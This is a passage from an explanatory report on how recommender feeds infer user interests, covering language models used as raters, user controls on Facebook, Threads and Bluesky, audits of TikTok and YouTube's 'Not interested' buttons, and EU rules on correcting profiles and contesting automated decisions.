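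The extension hides a post if 40% of raters call it toxic, even though most raters would not. An average can also conceal disagreement. Suppose Democrats give one post five points out of five and Republicans give it one, while both parties give another post three. Both posts average three, but Diverse Approval ranks posts by the lower of the two parties' scores, so it would reject the first and could show the second. The drawback is that it can also reject a post that matters a great deal to one group but means nothing to the other.

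A survey model can at least make different predictions for Ana and her neighbour, whereas a quality score usually applies to everyone. After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to secret quality scores for news publishers. Readers had no say in that decision, including those who valued Breitbart. According to Roose and colleagues, CNN and National Public Radio became more visible, and the partisan pages Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

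A company can use a user survey to justify a decision it has already made. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that supports a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the survey wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Ranking by what users say they want also has a drawback, since on Twitter it showed them fewer posts from their political opponents.

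### Language models as raters

Language models can rate far more items than people can, and companies have started using them to judge recommendations. How well the models do this depends partly on whose judgement they are supposed to match.

*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) compared a model's pass-or-fail verdicts with those of human experts. The model and the experts agreed on 87% of predicted item tags, 68% of the interests attributed to users and 57% of the explanations for recommendations. Random guessing would have matched the experts 50% of the time. The researchers also trained a version of the model on human verdicts, so they still needed human judges.

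Experts can't say whether a particular listener would enjoy a podcast, so *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) asked the listeners. A model used profiles of 47 users to judge whether recommended episodes suited them, and the users gave 277 ratings of their own. For 17% of the episodes, the model judged the recommendation suitable but the user did not.

This tendency to approve too much is common enough that *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) has its judge reject items by default. The judge infers the user's interests from her history and approves only items whose descriptions match them. Unlike an ordinary test on past data, it can approve something she has never seen. But if Ana's history is full of flood reports, it will probably approve another one, because it uses the same record as the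 recommender.

A judge that is often wrong about individual items may still be able to tell which of two recommenders is better. If it gives every film one star too many, all its ratings are wrong, but it still puts the recommenders in the right order. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) therefore measures both kinds of accuracy by having a model judge items that users have already rated. For the order of the recommenders it uses Kendall's τ:

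τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three recommenders form three pairs. If the model reverses one pair, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, and if it orders all three correctly, τ is 1. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach to explanations, comparing how 14 language models and 216 people rate and rank them on six qualities.

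Platforms and researchers don't always check a model's judgements before using them in a feed. The Diverse Approval ranking used a language model to guess what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, and Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate those guesses. Of the five rankings, Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. Its designers might have found out why by showing a few hundred of the chosen posts to real Republicans and Democrats.

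## Can people correct their own profiles?

Ana knows why she watched the flood report twice, and no editor, rater or language model does. On older social networks, she could have acted on that knowledge by unfollowing an account. But in a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged that the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of posts from accounts people never chose to follow. Ana needs other controls to change which strangers' videos she sees, and some of them constrain the ranking much more than others.

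### What each control changes

| Control | What it does to the system | What can bring the content back |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one item ("Not interested") | Adds evidence against similar items | Watching similar items later |
| Exclude a word or topic | Removes or reduces items that match | Items that the filter fails to recognise |
| Edit an inferred interest | Changes a readable label, which the ranking may combine with other signals | Those other signals |
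| Reset the profile | Makes the system start learning again | Later behaviour |
| Switch to a feed without profiling | Stops the ranking from using the profile | Posts from followed accounts, or switching back |
| Describe a wish in words | Has a language model turn the request into an adjustment | The adjustment's expiry, or other signals |

Excluding a topic depends on software that can identify what a video is about. The language model that Kaplan and colleagues used to sort TikTok videos recognised 79% of the cooking videos that human raters had identified. A filter with the same detection rate would let through about one in five cooking videos. Trattner points out that TikTok itself says its topic controls do not eliminate a subject entirely.

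A reset removes correct inferences along with the wrong one. If Ana resets her feed to get rid of flood reports, the app also loses the inference that she likes pasta, and she is back to the cold-start problem. On Instagram she can keep the accounts she follows, but the app starts personalising again from whatever she does next. If she watches the next flood report in alarm, the app may make the same wrong inference again within days.

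### Facebook's list of interests

Facebook has its own version of Instagram's Your Algorithm page, where people can add or remove inferred interests. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the company added a box where people can type what they want to see. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, and Facebook says that recommendations respond immediately. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Ana could then say that she dislikes flood footage, not the news channel that posted it.

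If Ana adds gardening as a topic, Meta's system has no record of her watching gardening videos. It therefore gives a newly added topic extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). After that, gardening's weight presumably depends on her behaviour, as with any other topic.

Meta has dealt with scarce corrections before. Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons supplied far fewer data points than likes and other interactions, which generated billions of examples (Meta, 2022). Meta's engineers had to train a model to predict people's preferences from these few taps, then add the result to a system that already used thousands of signals. The new written requests are also combined with existing signals, so they don't guarantee Ana a feed without floods.

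She also can't remove an interest that the page doesn't show her. Explanations attached to individual posts help a little. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) announced that "Why Am I Seeing This?" would extend to Reels, so that people could see which of their past activities may have led to a recommendation. But knowing that she got a video because she watched floods doesn't by itself let her stop the system from using that as evidence of her interests.

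### Asking in words

People can make distinctions in written requests that they can't make with menus. Trattner's example is "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", which specifies a source, a subject and a quantity.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can ask to see more or less of something by writing a public post that starts with "Dear Algo". The request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta suggested using it to see more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a television series that the user hasn't watched yet. Three days may be long enough to avoid spoilers, but it doesn't help much if someone has stopped gambling and never wants to see betting videos again.

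Attie, an app from the social network Bluesky, builds a whole new feed from a user's description, whereas Threads uses a description to temporarily adjust a ranking that Meta designed. Bluesky already let anyone publish a feed for others to subscribe to, but they had to write code to make one. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reported in March that Attie was still invitation-only.

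### A feed with adjustable weights

MySky, another feed on Bluesky, lets people change the ranking formula itself. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Georgetown University run it, and it had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026, according to *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026). Its founders include Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes a settings panel that follows the stages of the recommender in order. It shows a feed that takes 30% of its posts from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. The user can also set how old posts can be, from a few hours to a week, and choose to see more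 or less politics.

Each post then gets one score for predicted engagement and another for how constructive it is. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that an angry post can count as constructive if it helps people relate across a disagreement. The two scores count equally by default, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, and users can change the balance.

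Suppose an insult aimed at a politician scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a nurse's account of a ward closure scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the nurse's post ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.50. If a user sets the weights to 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for constructiveness, the insult ranks higher, by 0.74 to 0.52. On X, the company chooses weights like these for everyone.

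These sliders change what the feed is optimised for, but they don't correct its inferences about a person. MySky still predicts engagement from past behaviour. If it wrongly infers that Ana likes posts about floods, she can reduce the share of posts that come from her past interests, but she would then see fewer pasta posts too. Its "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where each post came from and how each part of the formula affected its position. Another Bluesky feed, described on For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, traces recommendations further by showing which of a user's own likes led to a post. It also lets her review her earlier "show more" and "show less" signals.

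MySky plans to let people describe their ideal feed in words as well. Its code is open, and the project aims to let anyone study the algorithm as well as use it (Stray, 2026, *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*). The 60,000 people sought out an adjustable feed, and the figure doesn't show how many of them adjust it.

### What TikTok did when accounts changed their minds

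The most careful recent test of whether corrections work is the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, published in 2026. To compare different reactions fairly, they copied one account's viewing history to new accounts. They recorded the messages the TikTok app sent about what the original account watched, then resent them to TikTok, altered to look as if they came from a new account. In a check of this method, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history.

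The researchers tested cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic and three phases of 200 videos per run.

In the first phase, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching everything on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. By the end, 38 to 44.5% of its feed was on the topic.

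The second phase tested ways of undoing this. Some clones skipped every video. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested", which users can do only by long-pressing a video or opening the Share menu. In a preliminary test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. The button may work better than this suggests, because each press had to offset a video that the account had just watched to the end.

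In the third phase, half of the clones went back to watching videos on the topic while their twins kept skipping or rejecting them. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if the clone that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| | Share of a feed with no shown interest | Share after showing interest | "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not interested" |
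|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested", so explicit rejection had a more lasting effect. But the test could miss cases where the topic came back less strongly. For example, if the twin account that kept rejecting cooking saw 10 cooking videos out of 200, the researchers would count a difference only if the other account saw at least 25.

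It is also debatable how many of these relapses were faults, because an account that watches every cooking video it is shown looks just like a person who has started to enjoy cooking again. A few weak moments by someone trying to give up betting would also look like renewed interest. Kaplan and colleagues found fewer relapses for betting than for the other topics, but five runs are too few to show that TikTok treats betting differently.

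### Why the same button can seem to work and to fail

Many TikTok users say that "Not interested" doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues accept that these users may be right about their own feeds, since a statistically significant reduction can still be smaller than people expected. Earlier tests of YouTube suggest some reasons for the gap.

The largest of these came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. For *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), 22,722 volunteers installed an extension that put a "Stop recommending" button on YouTube. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for comparison, nothing, depending on the volunteer's group. The researchers then looked for later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of them and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, compared with 12% for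 "Dislike" and 11% for "Not interested".

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a very different result for the same button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage and worked better than any other method they tried. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations next to a video.

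YouTube may have improved the button between the two studies, but who pressed it probably matters more. An automated account has a short history and one interest, and it presses the button every time. Mozilla's volunteers had often used YouTube for years, and after rejecting a video they went on watching whatever they liked, including similar videos. Mozilla also looked for similarity to a particular rejected video, while Liu and colleagues measured how much of the homepage a whole topic took up. Like Liu and colleagues' study, the TikTok audit used new accounts that kept pressing the button, so its 4.75% is probably better than most people would get.

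"Don't recommend channel" probably did best in Mozilla's test because the system can leave out everything from that channel without inferring what the viewer disliked about a video.

### A signal or a rule

These results depend mainly on whether the system treats a correction as one more piece of evidence or as a rule that the person's later behaviour doesn't change. Every designer of such a control has to choose between the two.

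Suppose an app gives Ana a score of 6 for floods and shows her flood videos whenever the score is above zero. Pressing "Not interested" subtracts 10, and each flood video she finishes adds 1. Ana presses the button, her score drops to −4, and the app stops showing her flood videos. A month later, her sister sends her five flood videos from a storm. Ana watches them all, her score rises to 1, and the app starts recommending flood videos again, although she never withdrew her request.

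A binding rule would keep the five clips from affecting what the app shows her, but it would also keep the app from responding to a real change in what she needs. If the river near her parents' house rose again next spring, the app would withhold local warnings along with disaster footage from the other side of the world. She might have forgotten by then that she had set the rule.

YouTube gave another argument against rules in its response to Mozilla's report. It said its controls deliberately do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That concern is reasonable when someone blocks all news from the other political side, but it is a weak reason to keep showing weight-loss videos to a person recovering from an eating disorder.

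Trattner proposes letting users decide how binding a correction should be. They could make separate requests to see less of a topic, pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice, and only the request to see less would adapt to their later behaviour. A pause should last as long as the app said it would, even if the user reads an article on the topic in the meantime. It should not affect the accounts the user follows or their search results.

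When someone's behaviour contradicts a correction, the platform could also ask them about it. After Ana watched the five storm clips, the app could have asked whether she wanted floods back in her feed, and kept them out until she answered. Facebook already asks follow-up questions when people reject a post, so this would be a small addition. The questions would have to be rare, since a person trying to avoid betting would not want a weekly reminder of it.

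### Few people use the controls, and a control can please without working

Cunningham and colleagues say that at most a few percent of users on most platforms use such controls. One explanation is that many people don't know the controls exist. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% didn't know about the "Not interested" button. Of those who did, about 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is nearly half of the whole sample and far more than a few percent. The two figures probably measure different things, because people in a survey may count a button they pressed once, years ago, while a company is more likely to count recent use in its logs.

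Kaplan and colleagues cite research that attributes low use to controls being hard to use or having little effect. Either problem would give people good reason not to bother with them. Low use also limits what improving the controls can achieve, which is why Trattner argues that they cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

There is little evidence on whether correcting a profile makes people more satisfied. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues gave people a social media feed with settings that worked for some and changed the feed at random for others. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked, and they often blamed themselves when the feed didn't do what they expected. When the researchers asked about real social media, people's satisfaction was only weakly related to their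 use of the existing controls. Many relied on improvised methods instead, such as scrolling quickly past things they didn't want.

The YouTube users who knew about "Not interested" rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, but the placebo result makes that score hard to interpret. A convincing test of Your Algorithm would compare people who have the real page with people whose edits secretly do nothing, and check both groups' feeds and satisfaction after several weeks. Meta could easily run this experiment, though it would have to decide whether deceiving the second group was acceptable. Trattner suggests measuring whether an excluded topic comes back before the promised date, which is simpler and needs no deception.

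### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering content must let users directly choose and change the one they prefer. Article 27 doesn't require platforms to create those options, but Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Meta's American settlement gives teenagers a similar choice.

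Article 38 doesn't say how long the choice must last. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this, complaining that Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choices. Meta said it would appeal.

Neither article requires a platform to offer a reset or to let people correct a particular inference. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend that children be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when assessing whether a platform meets its duties to minors. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission is still preparing, could extend such protections to adults.

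The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them and to have inaccurate data corrected. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the right to correction covers profiles and scores as well as the data used to produce them. In principle, Ana could therefore demand that a platform delete a false interest in floods. Showing that the interest is inaccurate would be harder, because she did watch the videos and nobody has defined how much someone must like a topic for it to count as an interest. If her profile is a list of several hundred numbers, it is even less clear what correcting one of them would mean.

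Users also have to find a mistake before they can correct it. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, compared the files that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube send to people who request their data. TikTok and Instagram included a list of inferred interests, and YouTube did not. YouTube supplied a viewing history going back to the start of the account, TikTok about six months and Instagram at most two weeks. An Instagram user's file may therefore lack the evidence behind a label. None of the files explained why the companies collected each kind of data, which the GDPR requires. After surveying 400 people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, the researchers concluded that the files fell well short of the law's requirement for clear and intelligible information, although Instagram's were easier to understand than the others.

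### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a right to human judgement. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that people explicitly consent to and decisions that are necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the company must still let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

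A feed meets the first part of the test because software alone decides what Ana sees next, but it usually fails the second. The regulation's examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. Showing Ana a flood report instead of a pasta recipe has no legal effect and, on its own, changes little for her. A thousand such choices might together affect her a good deal, but Article 22 refers to "a decision", and it is hard to say which one she should contest.

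Under the 2018 guidelines, targeted advertising will often fall outside Article 22, but may fall within it if it exploits a person's known vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans, takes one out and ends up deeper in debt. Betting offers aimed at a recovering addict look very similar. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a driving job could also argue that the system deprived her of an opportunity, though she would have to show that missing one advertisement affected her about as seriously as a rejection.

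In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's highest court read "decision" broadly, holding that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a bank then relies on heavily. By that reasoning, a platform couldn't escape Article 22 just because its software only recommends. But the person in that case had been refused a loan, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a feed's effects are serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

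If Article 22 did apply to ordinary ranking, the guidelines would require any human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who glanced at a feed and approved it wouldn't meet that standard. No company could review billions of rankings a day this way, so platforms would have to rely on consent, reserve human review for people who asked for it, or stop profiling.

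European law does give people who post videos a right to human review. If a platform removes or demotes a video for breaking its rules, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets the creator complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Viewers can use the same procedure if they report a video and the platform leaves it up. Ana has no such complaint, because she only wants to see fewer flood reports, and they break no rules.
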